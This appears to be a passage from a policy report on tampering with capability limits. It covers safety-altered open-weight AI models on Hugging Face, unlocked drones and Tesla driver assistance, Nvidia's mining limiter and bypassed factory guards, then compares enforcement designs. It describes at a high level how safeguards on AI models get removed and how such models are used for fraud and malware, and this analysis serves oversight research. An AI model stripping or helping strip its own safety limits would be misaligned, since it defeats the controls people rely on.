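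The figures from 10a Labs are the most useful for judging growth. People published about 89 newly altered models a month before the automated tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The tool accounted for 54% of new alterations in early 2026, so alterations made without it also increased, to roughly 155 a month. No person checked the AI model's sorting, but an error that stayed the same over time would hardly affect the trend.

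On average, other users had repackaged each original 2.4 times in smaller formats that run on home computers, so deleting the original does not remove every copy of the model. One account that had produced 936 of the copies later disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs says the account's models are still available elsewhere but doesn't report how many.

None of these counts gives a tampering rate. Hugging Face hosted over 2 million models in September 2025, so the 8,608 altered models Sokhansanj counted made up about 0.4% of them, but that is a share of files, not of models in use. The altered models had 43.1 million downloads, only slightly more than the 38.4 million of a single popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which suggests that they account for a small share of use. However, a download is even weaker evidence of use than the sale of a defeat device. A rented computer may download the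 same model again each time it starts, while one downloaded copy can serve thousands of people through an app. The counts also miss models that people alter but don't share, and people who only leave out a filter.

Evidence of harm is even scarcer. 10a Labs found 1,643 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended altered models, and classed 411 of them as malicious by design, such as those meant for fraud or writing malware. But a published project may have no users or victims. NPR reports isolated cases, such as a person in a chat room for Islamic State supporters who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. People also use altered models for legitimate work, including security research. The developers of an open-weight model cannot see what people ask it, so there is no equivalent of the police crash reports that let Ontario compare the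 years before and after its speed limiter law.

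## Field records from drones, driver assistance, graphics chips and factory machines

Drones, driver-assistance systems, graphics chips and factory machines are among the widely used machines most similar to robots and AI hardware. All of them have had capability limits, and each limit has failed at least in part. Users removed some limits, makers withdrew others, and the graphics chip's maker disabled its limit by accident.

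### No-fly zones in DJI drones

DJI, a Chinese company, is the world's largest maker of civilian drones. For about a decade, its software kept American pilots from flying over airport runways, power plants and other sensitive places. According to Fortune (2015), the drone used satellite positioning to compare its location with a map of no-fly zones. The app warned a pilot who came near a zone, and the drone would not enter it. In late 2015 DJI announced a mandatory update that covered the United States and Europe.

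Tom's Guide's *DJI will stop restricting its drones from flying over sensitive areas* dates the restrictions to at least 2013, so the American block lasted between nine and twelve years, depending on the start date. DJI set up the system itself, so it was a capability limit but not a mandated one. DJI also controlled unlocking, and a pilot with a good reason to fly in a zone, such as a surveyor, could ask the company for access. Esri's *Unlock DJI No-Fly Zones in Site Scan Flight for ArcGIS*, a guide for users of a drone-mapping app, describes a phone-number check and, for some zones, a request for authorisation through DJI's website.

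DJI removed the block in the European Union in 2024 and in the United States on 13 January 2025. DJI (2025) announced that the old no-fly zones would become "Enhanced Warning Zones", based on data from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The app still warns pilots near airports, nuclear plants and wildfires but no longer stops them, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*. DroneDJ's *No more automatic No-Fly Zones* (2025) notes that pilots now bear full responsibility.

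DJI presented the change as consistent with the aims of Remote ID, the FAA's rule that drones must broadcast their identity and position in flight. In the tampering inequality, the block raised c by making a forbidden flight harder, while Remote ID raises p, the chance of being caught. Remote ID is a poor substitute for the block when a pilot makes an honest mistake, because it only helps the authorities find a careless beginner after a flight near a runway that the block would have prevented.

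These announcements show when the block ended but not how well it had worked. Judging that would require knowing how many flights it prevented, how many pilots altered their drones, and how many bought a brand without a block. DJI's decision did work like a repeal, because it lifted the limit from most of the company's consumer and professional models in the country at once.

### Unlocking Tesla's driver assistance

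Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road. Tesla locks it in countries where the authorities have not approved it, so the law backs this limit. American carmakers can certify their own compliance, but in Europe FSD was still waiting for approval in July 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Stockholm's traffic authority had refused to let Tesla test it there, citing accidents in other countries and safety concerns in Tesla's data. Tesla enthusiasts who wanted the authority to say yes sent it many emails and complaints.

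By the spring of 2026, some owners had stopped waiting. For about €500, they could buy a small module that plugs into the car's internal network and, Carscoops reports, can make the car behave as if it were in a country where FSD is allowed. A false input was therefore enough to defeat the limit, as it is with a truck's speed limiter.

The modules began to spread widely in March, according to a post quoted by Teslarati (2026), and Tesla responded within weeks. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that by 5 April Tesla had sent owners in South Korea emails and app notices threatening to end their access to the service. By 9 April owners in Europe, South Korea, China and Turkey were saying, in reports collected by Electrek, that Tesla had woken their cars remotely, detected the modules and removed FSD, leaving them with the basic Autopilot system. Some owners who had paid thousands of dollars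 for FSD lost it permanently.

For such an owner, the expected penalty could easily exceed the price of the module. If the owner paid €7,000 for FSD and Tesla detects one module in ten, the expected loss is €700, compared with €500 for the module. If Tesla detects half, the expected loss is €3,500. However, FSD is worth less than its price to an owner who cannot legally use it, because most of its value depends on the authorities approving it soon. An owner who no longer expects approval soon would lose little.

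The owners' reports show that Tesla can detect some modules, but they can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because owners whose modules went unnoticed had no reason to complain. The reports also cover only a few weeks, and sellers may since have made modules that are harder to detect. Tesla probably wanted to act quickly because a crash in a car with unapproved FSD could have hurt its chances of getting approval. A company with less to gain from the regulator's goodwill might have used the same technical powers more slowly or not at all.

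### Nvidia's limit on mining

In early 2021 people could earn money by "mining" the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which meant running repetitive calculations on graphics cards. Miners bought so many cards that gamers struggled to find any. Nvidia therefore designed its RTX 3060, released that February, to mine Ethereum at half speed, though no law required it to. The limit relied on changes to the chip, the card's built-in software and the driver, the program a computer uses to control the card.

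Nvidia was confident in the design. *PC Gamer* was told that "End users cannot remove the hash limiter from the driver", according to *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, because the driver, chip and built-in software checked one another through a secure handshake. (The hash rate is the speed of mining.)

The limit failed within about three weeks of the card's release. Some earlier reports of a hack were wrong because the miners were producing a different cryptocurrency, according to Tyson (2021) in *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*. Then Nvidia published a test driver for software developers that lacked part of the limiter's code. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reports that two German technology sites confirmed that cards ran at full speed with it. Nvidia admitted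 that it had included internal development code that removed the limit "in some configurations", and withdrew the driver. By then, other websites already had many copies, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*.

The handshake presumably worked as intended, since it was meant to reject drivers that outsiders had altered and this one came from Nvidia. Nobody had to break the limiter, so the episode shows little about how hard that would have been. It does show that a limit is only as secure as the least secure version of the software that its maker signs, including versions that engineers use for testing. Designers of limits for AI chips would face the same problem.

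The limit was voluntary, so miners who removed it risked no fine, and we can't infer from their behaviour how well legal penalties would deter owners. They also had an unusually strong motive. A miner with 100 limited cards could double their output with a free download, gaining as much as if they had bought 50 unlimited cards.

### Bypassed guards in German factories

Factory machines have the longest record of the four. Many have a guard, such as a door or cover, and an interlock, which stops dangerous movements while the guard is open. Well before 2006, European law required these protections and required that they not be easy to bypass. Yet accident investigators in German metalworking firms kept finding guards that somebody had disabled.

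Nobody knew how common this tampering was, because the insurers' accident statistics had no category for it. The insurers' researchers thought a complete count would tie up inspectors for years, since the metal industry alone had about 133,000 firms. They asked 940 people for estimates instead, as Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) describe in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*. About 65% were inspectors or company safety specialists, and the rest were other people on the insurers' training courses. The insurers repeated the survey with different questions between 2020 and 2022, and DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's public accident insurers, gives the results in *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*. The earlier study's split between permanent and temporary tampering comes from Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices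 of machines*.

| | 2006 study | 2020–2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| People questioned | 940 | 839 |
| Industries | Mainly metalworking | All |
| What they estimated | Share of safeguards | Share of machines |
| Permanently bypassed | 14% | 10% |
| Temporarily bypassed | 23% | 17.2% |
| Total | 37% | 27.2% |
| Total for wood and metal firms | Not separate | 39.6% |

The fall from 37% to 27.2% is not evidence of improvement, because the later survey covered industries with less tampering and counted machines instead of safeguards. A DGUV press release on the first study incorrectly applied the 37% to machines. If every machine had two safeguards and workers bypassed each independently 37% of the time, 60% of machines would have at least one bypassed safeguard. A worker who bypasses one guard may well bypass the other, which would lower that figure, but not below 37%. The later estimate for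 wood and metal firms was 39.6% of machines, which could mean that tampering there fell or hardly changed. Of the respondents to the later survey, 57% thought tampering had become less common over ten years and 18.5% thought it had become more common.

Both totals are also opinions. In 2006, safety specialists employed by the firms gave a lower figure than the whole group did, though it was still nearly a third. The later survey recruited people through trade fairs, journals and social media, and those who had seen serious tampering may have been more willing to reply. Even if the true rate were half the estimate, it would still be far above the rates European inspectors recorded for truck speed limiters.

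British evidence supports this but does not include a rate of bypassing. HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, a small study of computer-controlled machine tools, found that managers, supervisors and operators all regarded bypassing as normal.

### Why workers bypass guards

Insurers' inspectors also examined 202 cases of tampering in detail, usually during routine visits. Apfeld and colleagues warn that this sample favours tampering that is easy to see. The tampering was not limited to old machines, since 58% of the machines dated from 1995 or later. About half had the CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU rules.

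Bypassing a guard took 12 minutes on average, and three-quarters of the cases needed no special tool or purchase. Operators could quickly undo 90% of the bypasses, such as before an inspection. In nineteen cases the manufacturer's own service staff had shown the firm how to bypass the guard, and in ten the manufacturer had supplied the means. In the later survey, 21% of respondents had seen a manufacturer's employees bypass safeguards at their firms.

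Workers therefore had almost nothing to lose by bypassing a guard, and what they gained was mostly time. In the 940 questionnaires, 43% of the reasons given concerned faster work, pressure to perform or higher output. Convenience and awkward machine design were also common answers. Some workers had no real choice, because about 30 to 40% of the machines on which somebody had bypassed a guard for automatic running or setting up offered no safe way to do that job with the guard working. After bypassing a guard for a particular task, workers left it bypassed during automatic running in more than two-thirds of cases.

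Operators also thought the risk was small, rating the danger at 2.5 on average on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), while inspectors rated it at 4.2. Apfeld and colleagues attribute the gap to experience, since a worker who has opened a running machine a thousand times without injury comes to believe that nothing will happen. The 202 machines had been involved in 27 accidents and 13 near misses, although the bypass did not necessarily cause them all. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022), a news item from a French occupational safety body, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany to bypassed safeguards. It cites the later survey as its source, but that survey asked whether accidents had happened at a firm, not how many, so the survey alone can't support the number.

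A factory owner, unlike a haulage firm that wants its trucks limited, often gains when workers bypass a guard, because output rises. Managers tolerated the tampering in nearly 60% of the 202 cases. In the later survey, respondents from firms that tolerated bypassing estimated that it affected 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% at other firms. Accidents caused by bypassing had happened at 36.8% of the tolerant firms and 17.9% of the others. Tolerance probably encourages tampering, but the causation could also run the other way, since managers have little choice but to tolerate bypassing if their machines cannot do their work with the guards closed.

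### Whether guards that fit the work last longer

If workers bypass guards because the guards get in the way, they should bypass less obstructive guards less often. The later survey indirectly supports this. In that survey, 45% of respondents had found that workers bypassed movable guards frequently or permanently, compared with 32% for fixed guards. The figure was 15% for protective devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when somebody reaches through a beam. DGUV attributes the low figure to people finding these devices less of a hindrance.

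But a light barrier may also be harder to bypass than a door switch. If so, the difference reflects the difficulty of bypassing each device as well as the benefit. Some firms may also have few light barriers and so rarely see anybody bypass one. A better test would compare tampering on machines that are identical except that only some have a safe mode for watching the tool at work.

The tasks that prompt bypassing are stronger evidence. Respondents most often named fault-finding (63%), setting up (52%) and repair (51%), which all require a worker to watch the machine move, often at close range. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) likewise traces much of the tampering to machines that offer no safe way to set them up or find faults. If a machine could run slowly with the door open while the operator held down a button, operators would have much less reason to disable the door switch.

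Standards have moved in this direction. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2007), an amendment to the international standard on interlocks, attributed bypassing mainly to shortcomings in machine design. It let designers remove the foreseeable reasons for bypassing, for example by providing an operating mode for each task. Designers who relied on the interlock switch itself had to make it harder to bypass, for instance by hiding it or fastening it permanently.

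The amendment also suggested an outcome check that the machine can run itself, without an inspector. A working door switch changes its signal whenever somebody opens the door, but a bypassed one always sends the same signal. If the operator has loaded 200 parts through a door that has apparently stayed shut all day, the control system can detect that something is wrong.

The final draft of the current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), includes guidance on assessing people's motivation to bypass an interlock. It also grades switches that respond only to a matching coded part. The highest grade has more than 1,000 codes, so a part taken from another machine is unlikely to work. Like a separate password for each truck, this makes each further copy of the bypass harder (it raises m in the earlier formula). Coding achieves little if the manufacturer delivers a spare coded part with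 the machine, as some respondents to the later German survey reported.

The EU's new rules for machinery apply from 20 January 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*). The consultancy Conformance says that machines with an online connection will need protection against accidental or malicious corruption and must record changes to their software. Inspectors would then be able to see the history of changes, which they mostly could not do on North American trucks in 2007. In January 2026, however, a group of industry associations asked for a delay to the cybersecurity provisions (CEMA, 2026, *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions*).

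### What the factory surveys leave out about robots

These surveys are of limited use for judging how often people tamper with robots. The 2006 inspections covered only stationary machines, which excludes mobile robots such as legged, humanoid and delivery robots. The later survey divided its results by industry and type of safeguard, not by type of machine, so its figures for fences would count robot arms together with presses and saws.

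The lack of a count does not show that tampering is rare. German insurers had no figures for bypassed guards until they asked, and then the estimates came to more than a third. Robots may give people similar reasons to tamper. A warehouse robot that stops whenever somebody walks past delays its owner's work, just as a machine that stops whenever somebody opens a door does.

### Machines that depend on the maker's servers

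Tesla could respond to tampering within weeks because its cars stay in contact with the company. A lathe maker usually cannot see what happens to the machine after delivery. Nvidia could remove its faulty driver from its website, but not from the computers of people who had already downloaded it.

A connection also makes it more expensive to keep a limit off. Suppose again that it costs €100,000 to first break a limit and 10,000 users share the cost. On an unconnected machine, each pays €10 once. If the maker of a connected machine blocks the break every month, and each new break costs as much as the first, each user pays €600 over five years. Later breaks may well be cheaper, because the people who find them learn from the earlier ones, but users still have to keep paying.

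Owners can avoid this by disconnecting the machine, if it still does what they want offline. A graphics card can mine without contacting Nvidia's servers, so a miner who has a driver without the limit can decline later updates. A connection therefore protects a limit best when the machine needs the maker's servers for its main job, as a hosted AI model does.

Some machines can detect tampering without a server. Bosch's e-bike motors check for tuning kits, and a factory machine can detect a door signal that never changes. But such a detector needs updates to cover new methods of tampering.

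The drawback of a connection is that the maker can use it to remove a limit as well as to defend it. DJI could use its apps to turn the no-fly zones on most of its American drones into warnings. No law required the company to block flights there, so it could drop the block on its own.

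## Which enforcement designs have held up

A legal mandate stops a maker from choosing to drop a limit, as DJI did, but the government still has to decide what to measure, whom to check and whom to punish. Hardly any government has tested enforcement designs against each other, so most of the evidence comes from places that tried only one, often after a disaster and alongside several other changes.

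### New South Wales and the chain of responsibility

On 24 January 2012 a truck with two trailers collided with a car at Menangle, near Sydney, and killed three members of one family. Police and the state's road agency responded by investigating the haulage company as well as the driver. They searched its premises under a warrant and audited its trucks' speeds. According to *Heavy vehicle enforcement operations in NSW* (2013), the audit found 229 trucks in one fleet that needed further examination for tampering. A roadside officer would need weeks to stop that many trucks and would probably miss the pattern across the fleet.

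The state also stepped up roadside inspections. In August and September 2012, officers inspected 611 trucks and alleged that 23 (4%) had non-compliant speed limiters, one of which allowed more than 140 km/h, according to Fully Loaded's *Operation Steel nets hundreds of infringements* (2012). Fully Loaded's *Year-long crackdown on trucks delivers results for NSW* (2013) reports that over the whole year, officers inspected more than 2,500 trucks and grounded 93 because of their limiters, again about 4%. The number of heavy vehicles detected above 105 km/h fell by 79%.

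A fall of that size probably reflects some real change, but the figures are the government's own and there was no control group. The number of detections also depends on how much traffic passes the cameras and patrols and how many hours they operate. In Ontario, where researchers had a comparison group, speeding also fell among other drivers, though by less than among truck drivers. Drivers in New South Wales may also have slowed down because they feared the police, without restoring limiters that had been altered.

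Some owners kept tampering with their limiters. Trucksales' *NSW* (2014) reports that in the first week of December 2014, officers read the engine computers of 264 trucks and found that 33 had altered limiters. That is 12.5%, three times the share of trucks grounded in 2012, but tampering had not necessarily tripled, because officers inspected nearly 10,000 trucks that week and may have read the computers of only the suspicious ones. If none of the other trucks had an altered limiter, the rate among all inspected trucks was about 0.3%.

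Under the "chain of responsibility" in Australian transport law, anyone who helps bring about an offence on the road can share liability for it, including the operator, whoever schedules the trips or loads the truck, and the customer. A customer who insists on a delivery time that no driver could lawfully meet can therefore be liable for the speeding. This gives the firm a reason to keep the limiter even when it and its driver would both prefer to remove it, because the firm and those who put pressure on it can be held liable too. After the Menangle crash, the road agency began prosecuting under these rules, and company directors received notices to appear in court.

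The fines were modest. Drivers faced a penalty of 2,252 Australian dollars, and Trucksales reports that one company was fined 10,000 for allowing tampering. For a firm with 229 altered trucks, a single fine of that size would be about 44 dollars a truck. A haulier loses much more when its trucks are taken off the road, and the prospect of a director in court is also a bigger threat than the fine.

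### Europe's redesigned tachograph

Europe tried to improve the recording device instead. The older digital tachograph relied on a sensor at the gearbox, so a false sensor signal produced a false record of driving time and speed. The European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2023) lists making fraud harder as one aim of the redesign. New trucks and buses have had to have a "smart" tachograph since June 2019 and an improved second version since August 2023.

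The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) requires the smart tachograph to record the vehicle's position at certain points in the working day. An inspector can compare those positions with the distance from the gearbox sensor. The second version also records border crossings and where the driver loads and unloads, and EU Reporter describes it as harder to tamper with and easier to update. Satellite signals can be faked too, so since 24 December 2025 new vehicles have needed a version that checks whether the signal is genuine, according to Eurowag's *Tachograph Forum organized by European Commission, DG MOVE* (2026).

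Officers can also read signs of manipulation by radio as a truck drives past. Ireland's Road Safety Authority says this reading only helps them choose which vehicles to stop for a fuller inspection. In the tampering inequality, it raises p for dishonest hauliers without adding inspectors, as long as there are already enough to stop the flagged trucks. The number of officers trained to analyse digital tachographs fell from 21,786 in 2017–2018 to 20,058 in 2019–2020.

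EU roadside inspection figures cannot show whether the redesigned "smart" tachograph works, because few of the vehicles checked had one. Manipulation and misuse of the tachograph fell from 14% of the offences inspectors found in 2017–2018 to 4% in 2019–2020, but only 3% of the vehicles checked in the later period had a smart tachograph. Even if nobody could cheat with the new device, it would have lowered the share only to about 13.6%. Most of the fall must have other causes. Britain had left the statistics, and most member states stopped inspections for four months during the pandemic. In 2021–2022 the share rose to 6%, with smart tachographs in 2% of the vehicles checked.

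How much fraud is detected depends heavily on the inspectors. In 2019–2020, manipulation and misuse made up 32% of roadside offences in the Netherlands, eight times the EU average. Actual fraud is unlikely to differ that much, so Dutch inspectors were probably better at finding it or looked for it more often.

Italian officials noticed that the fine for having no driving records was lower than the fines for what the records might reveal, so drivers and firms could save money by claiming they had none. Even a recorder that is hard to falsify achieves little if its owner can withhold the records for a smaller fine. Missing records made up 69% of the offences that Italian inspectors found at company premises.

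The European Union has also made it less attractive to use vans to avoid the rules for trucks. Since July 2026, vans above 2.5 tonnes have needed a smart tachograph when they carry goods across borders. German police soon found three such vans without one, fined the drivers and barred the vans from continuing, trans.info reports.

### Alcohol interlocks and the second car

An alcohol interlock stops a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. American courts and licensing authorities require interlocks for people convicted of drink-driving. These people have a stronger motive to remove the device than most truck owners have to remove theirs, but the authorities know who they are and can check each of them.

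The Washington Traffic Safety Commission's *Evaluation of the Washington State Ignition Interlock Pilot Program 2009* (2014) reports that the state required an interlock in 23,117 cases in 2009, and that 12,957 drivers had one installed. That is 56%, up from about a third of first offenders a few years earlier. The simplest way to escape the limit was never to install the interlock, although some of the drivers without one may have had no car.

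The devices logged every start, failed test and detected tampering attempt, and the companies that supplied them downloaded the logs at a service every 60 days. Of 11,202 drivers with complete records, 2,350 (21%) had tried to tamper at least once, for example by getting somebody else to blow. Those drivers averaged 11.6 attempts each. Few tampering rates are based on such good data, because the devices checked every driver continuously and nobody had to choose whom to stop. The 21% includes drivers whose attempts failed but leaves out attempts the devices did not detect.

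Another 8% of drivers started the car fewer than ten times a month, compared with an average of 98, which suggests that some of them were driving another vehicle. State law did not require an interlock in an employer's vehicle. *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* describes a New Mexico sample in which 76% of the interlock users re-arrested for drink-driving were in a car without one, so for these drivers using another car mattered much more than tampering.

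The Washington researchers then compared re-offending over two years with that of drivers who should have installed an interlock but hadn't.

| Drink-driving record | Offences per 100 drivers with an interlock | Offences per 100 drivers without one | Difference | Average months installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First offence | 7.2 | 7.6 | −5% (could be chance) | 10.4 |
| Second offence | 6.8 | 9.2 | −26% | 13.3 |
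| Third or later | 8.6 | 11.9 | −28% | 13.8 |

Earlier research had found that interlocks reduce re-offending while they are in the car, and that after removal drivers re-offend at the same rate as other offenders. If that is right, and offences are spread evenly over time, the 26% reduction for second offenders implies a reduction of about 47% while the device was in place (26 × 24 ÷ 13.3). That is slightly below the 50 to 90% range given in an older review, *Court Procedures for Handling Intoxicated Drivers*.

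The result for first offenders is harder to explain. The Washington Traffic Safety Commission pointed out that 28% of them had the interlock removed within four months. But a 47% reduction lasting 10.4 months should still have lowered their two-year total by about 20%, not 5%. The comparison is also biased, because the drivers without an interlock had chosen not to install one. They may have been more reckless, which would make the interlock look more effective than it is, or they may have driven less because their licences were suspended, which would make it look less effective.

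Comparisons between states are more favourable. *Motor Vehicle Safety*, a medical review, cites research in which states that required interlocks for all offenders had 26% fewer drunk drivers in fatal crashes than states with no such law. States that required them only for repeat offenders had 9% fewer. States that pass the stricter law may also police drink-driving harder, which could explain part of the difference.

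In 2011 Washington made removal of a driver's ignition interlock depend on behaviour. The driver now has to go four months without a failed or missed test, or a missed service, before the device comes off. GHSA (2023) compared re-offending in four states and found rates of 3.7% in Washington and 1.7% in Tennessee, against 5.6% in Arkansas and 6.0% in Iowa. When the researchers also counted extensions of the interlock period as re-offending, Washington had the highest rate, 63.1%. Because Washington's rule extends that period after a failed test, this measure partly counts enforcement of the rule as re-offending.

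Logs help only if somebody acts on them. In the State of Oregon's *Stakeholder Feedback About Oregon's Alcohol Ignition Interlock Device Program*, people involved in the programme said agencies lacked a good system for sharing the data in real time and had difficulty enforcing violations.

### Speed limiters for convicted speeders

Several American states are now applying the same design to speeding. Since 1 July 2026, Virginia judges have been able to order speed limiters for people convicted of reckless driving or excessive speeding (Boleman 2026, *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers*). The device uses satellite positioning and a map to find the local speed limit, and stops the car from accelerating past it, but cannot brake. A driver may exceed the limit by 5 mph for 30 seconds, twice each time the car is in use.

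Virginia's legislators seem to have learned from interlocks. The Code of Virginia's *Establishment of Intelligent Speed Assistance Program; penalty* requires offenders to install a limiter in every vehicle they own and forbids them to drive any other. The device must record each tampering attempt, and the supplier must be able to send the device's log to the authorities within 24 hours of collecting it. Only certified devices may be sold to offenders. Tampering can bring up to 12 months in jail and a fine of up to $2,500, according to WTOP's *Virginia will be 1st state to order reckless drivers to install speed-limiting* (2025).

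*States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* (Hurd, 2026) reports that about 100 Virginians had a speed limiter by early November, and that one was already in trouble for trying to tamper with it. One case among 100 people is consistent with a tampering rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. The Virginia figures also cover only four months, whereas drivers in Washington had their interlocks for about a year on average.

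Some speed-limiting devices have mistaken a motorway for a slower road beside it, which could hold a car to 35 mph among traffic doing 65. Similar errors helped turn truckers and farmers against the power reductions on American diesel engines. Convicted speeders are a much smaller group and attract less sympathy, so errors in their devices may do less political damage.

Offenders also seem more willing to accept limiters than interlocks. The older review found that fewer than 10% of drink-drivers accepted an interlock when the alternative was a suspended licence. Many evidently expected to drive anyway, and the campaign group MADD (2026) cites an estimate that 75% of people with suspended licences keep driving. In Virginia, Hurd writes, offenders tend to prefer the limiter to a licence that covers only commuting. People accept a device more readily when it lets them do something that would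 otherwise be forbidden.

Washington State, New Mexico, Georgia, Illinois and Maryland are setting up similar programmes. New York City will require a limiter for drivers caught speeding 16 times in a year, for at least 12 months the first time and 24 the second, according to Global NCAP's *New York mandates ISA for “super-speeders”*. The city will use speed cameras to identify these drivers, according to the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Stop Super Speeders Act Included in State Budget* (2026). The same cameras could help check whether the limiters are working, because a car with a working limiter should get hardly any further tickets.

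### Making manufacturers prevent tampering

Euro 7, the EU's latest emissions regulation, requires manufacturers to design vehicles so that people cannot readily tamper with the engine, the emissions controls, the computers that run them or the odometer. As adopted in 2024, it applies to new types of car and van from late November 2026 and to new types of truck and bus from May 2028.

Vehicles will also need on-board monitoring, which the European Commission's *Evaluation* (2025) defines as a system that can detect and communicate emissions above the limit. In effect, the vehicle checks its own emissions while somebody is driving it. But a person who alters the engine software may be able to alter the monitor too, so an independent measurement, such as a roadside exhaust reading, would still be necessary to show whether the monitor reports emissions correctly.

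Euro 7 has no track record yet, and similar earlier measures give little reason for confidence. The European e-bike standard has not stopped riders from buying tuning kits, and few American truck makers seem to have claimed the credit for fitting a limiter that nobody could disable. Manufacturers have more reason to keep improving their defences against tampering if regulators count altered vehicles by brand and penalise the worst brands.

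### The designs compared

The quality column in this table rates the evidence, not the design.

| Design | Main evidence | Quality of the evidence | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting checks at the roadside | Ontario trucks; New South Wales engine readings | Fair for finding offenders, poor for rates | False inputs leave a lawful number on the reader |
| Outcome checks on the road | British truck speeds; exhaust readings in Alberta and Europe | Good | Drivers avoid the site, or a lawful machine gives the same result |
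| Recurring inspections | Particle counts in Europe | Good on failures, poor on tampering | Owners restore the limit for the day |
| Keys held by the maker | European trucks and coaches; American pickups; e-bikes | Fair; the machines differ in other ways | Many owners want the limit gone and workshops sell the change |
| Remote control by the maker | Tesla's driver assistance | Poor; a few weeks of owners' reports | The machine works offline, or the maker drops the limit |
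| Automatic penalties in the machine | Bosch e-bike motors; American power cuts | Poor; no count with and without them | False alarms punish honest owners |
| Duties on sellers | American defeat devices; French ban on e-bike kits | Good on the size of the trade, poor on the effect | Sellers move abroad, copies are free, or prosecutions stop |
| Duties on operators and customers | New South Wales | Poor; government figures, no control group | Fines are small beside a fleet's gains |
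| Tamper-resistant recorders | Smart tachograph | Very poor; 2–3% of vehicles checked | Nobody stops the flagged trucks, or withholding records is cheap |
| Court-ordered devices with logs | Alcohol interlocks; Virginia's speed limiters | Good on tampering, fair on re-offending | The offender uses another car, or the device comes off |
| Anti-tampering duties on makers | Euro 7 | None yet | Nobody counts altered machines after approval |

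### Outcome checks beat setting checks

Measuring a vehicle's actual speed or emissions is a well-supported way to find tampering. Nearly half of the speeding trucks in Ontario showed a lawful speed-limiter setting, and counting exhaust particles detects missing filters that reading the car's fault codes can miss.

Volkswagen is the main counterexample. Its cars passed an outcome check for years because their software detected the laboratory test. An outcome check needs to be undetectable by the machine and unpredictable to the owner.

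Outcome checks are also poor at establishing guilt. When European police inspected trucks with very dirty exhaust, they found tampering in only 27 to 38% of them. Similarly, a truck above its limiter speed may be coasting downhill. After the Menangle crash, investigators used an audit of speeds to choose which trucks in the company's fleet to examine further. Using an outcome check to pick out suspect trucks and then reading their engine computers should work better than either check alone.

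### Keys held by makers beat keys held by owners

Inspectors found altered limiters on very few Dutch and Polish trucks, whose owners had no password, while the estimate for Australia was far higher. This comparison offers only limited support for withholding the password, because Dutch coach owners had no password either, and inspectors found altered limiters on coaches more than three times as often as on trucks.

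American pickups are a stronger objection. Their owners could not simply change the emissions software with a password, yet sellers supplied hundreds of thousands of defeat devices. E-bike riders also tune their motors, even though the makers control the settings.

How much the owner gains from removing a limit therefore seems to matter more than who holds the key. Keeping the key from owners adds perhaps a few hundred euros to the cost of removal. That deters a haulier who would gain €100 a year, but not a pickup owner who wants more power and no repair bills. Keeping the key with the maker is more effective on a machine that depends on the maker's servers.

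### Duties on a few sellers beat duties on many owners

The EPA's figures support this claim. Its estimate of 557,478 altered pickups came from 45 product lines, an average of about 12,400 trucks each. Stopping one product line could in principle prevent as many alterations as finding 12,400 owners. Misfuelling with leaded petrol likewise ended through changes at filling stations rather than among drivers.

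Customers can switch to another seller. France has banned e-bike tuning kits for years but has not published counts of tuned bikes from before and after the ban. Leaded petrol was an unusually easy target because nobody could download it or order it from a foreign website. A few political decisions can undo enforcement that depends on a few large cases, as the pardons of July 2026 did for nine people.

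The claim is probably right for physical parts and paid services, but no one has measured the size of the effect. It is weakest where people can make copies for free without a seller. Chain of responsibility has an advantage in those cases because the operator and the customer have premises and do business in the country, even if the person who altered the truck does not.

### Recurring checks beat one-off approval

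A one-off approval cannot detect later changes, and much of the tampering with diesel pickups happened in the first three years. Tens of thousands of vehicles failed Germany's first particle counts even though their models had once passed approval. Some of their particle filters had worn out rather than been tampered with, but recurring checks detect both.

Recurring checks can be useless for years if they measure the wrong thing. The smoke test used in European inspections could not detect a missing particulate filter, so diesel cars without one regularly passed. When checks are announced, owners can also restore the limit just for the day, as operators of German factory machines could easily do.

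One-off approval also keeps out machines that never had the limit, as with the Dutch seizures of e-bikes at the port of Rotterdam. Later inspections cannot easily do this. The better design combines approval at the border or factory with frequent, unannounced checks afterwards. Interlocks come closest to the ideal for later checks because they test the driver at every start.

### Limits that also serve the owner last longest

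Speed limiters have been compulsory on European trucks since the 1990s. They save fuel, and some hauliers pay to have them set even lower than the law requires. The limiters might therefore have survived without a law, so their long use is weak evidence of how well the law is enforced.

Other limits have failed even though they protected the people who had to use them. Congress repealed the American seat-belt interlock requirement after 14 months, and workers often bypass the guards that protect their hands from factory machines. Both were a daily inconvenience that helped only in a rare accident. A limit's survival depends on whether the owner notices a benefit that outweighs the trouble.

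Alcohol interlock laws are an exception because they have lasted even though hardly anyone who has an interlock wants it. Washington has had such laws since 1987, and every state had them by 2014. Interlock users are few and unpopular, so they have little chance of getting the laws repealed. The state can also give drivers a reason to accept the device. Among Washington drivers whose reason for installing an interlock was recorded, 43% did so to get a licence that let them keep driving.

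## How far the vehicle record applies to AI models and robots

Almost all the records on tampering concern machines that people alter one at a time and that eventually wear out. Robots have both of these properties but AI models have neither, so the vehicle record applies much better to robots.

### Five differences from vehicles

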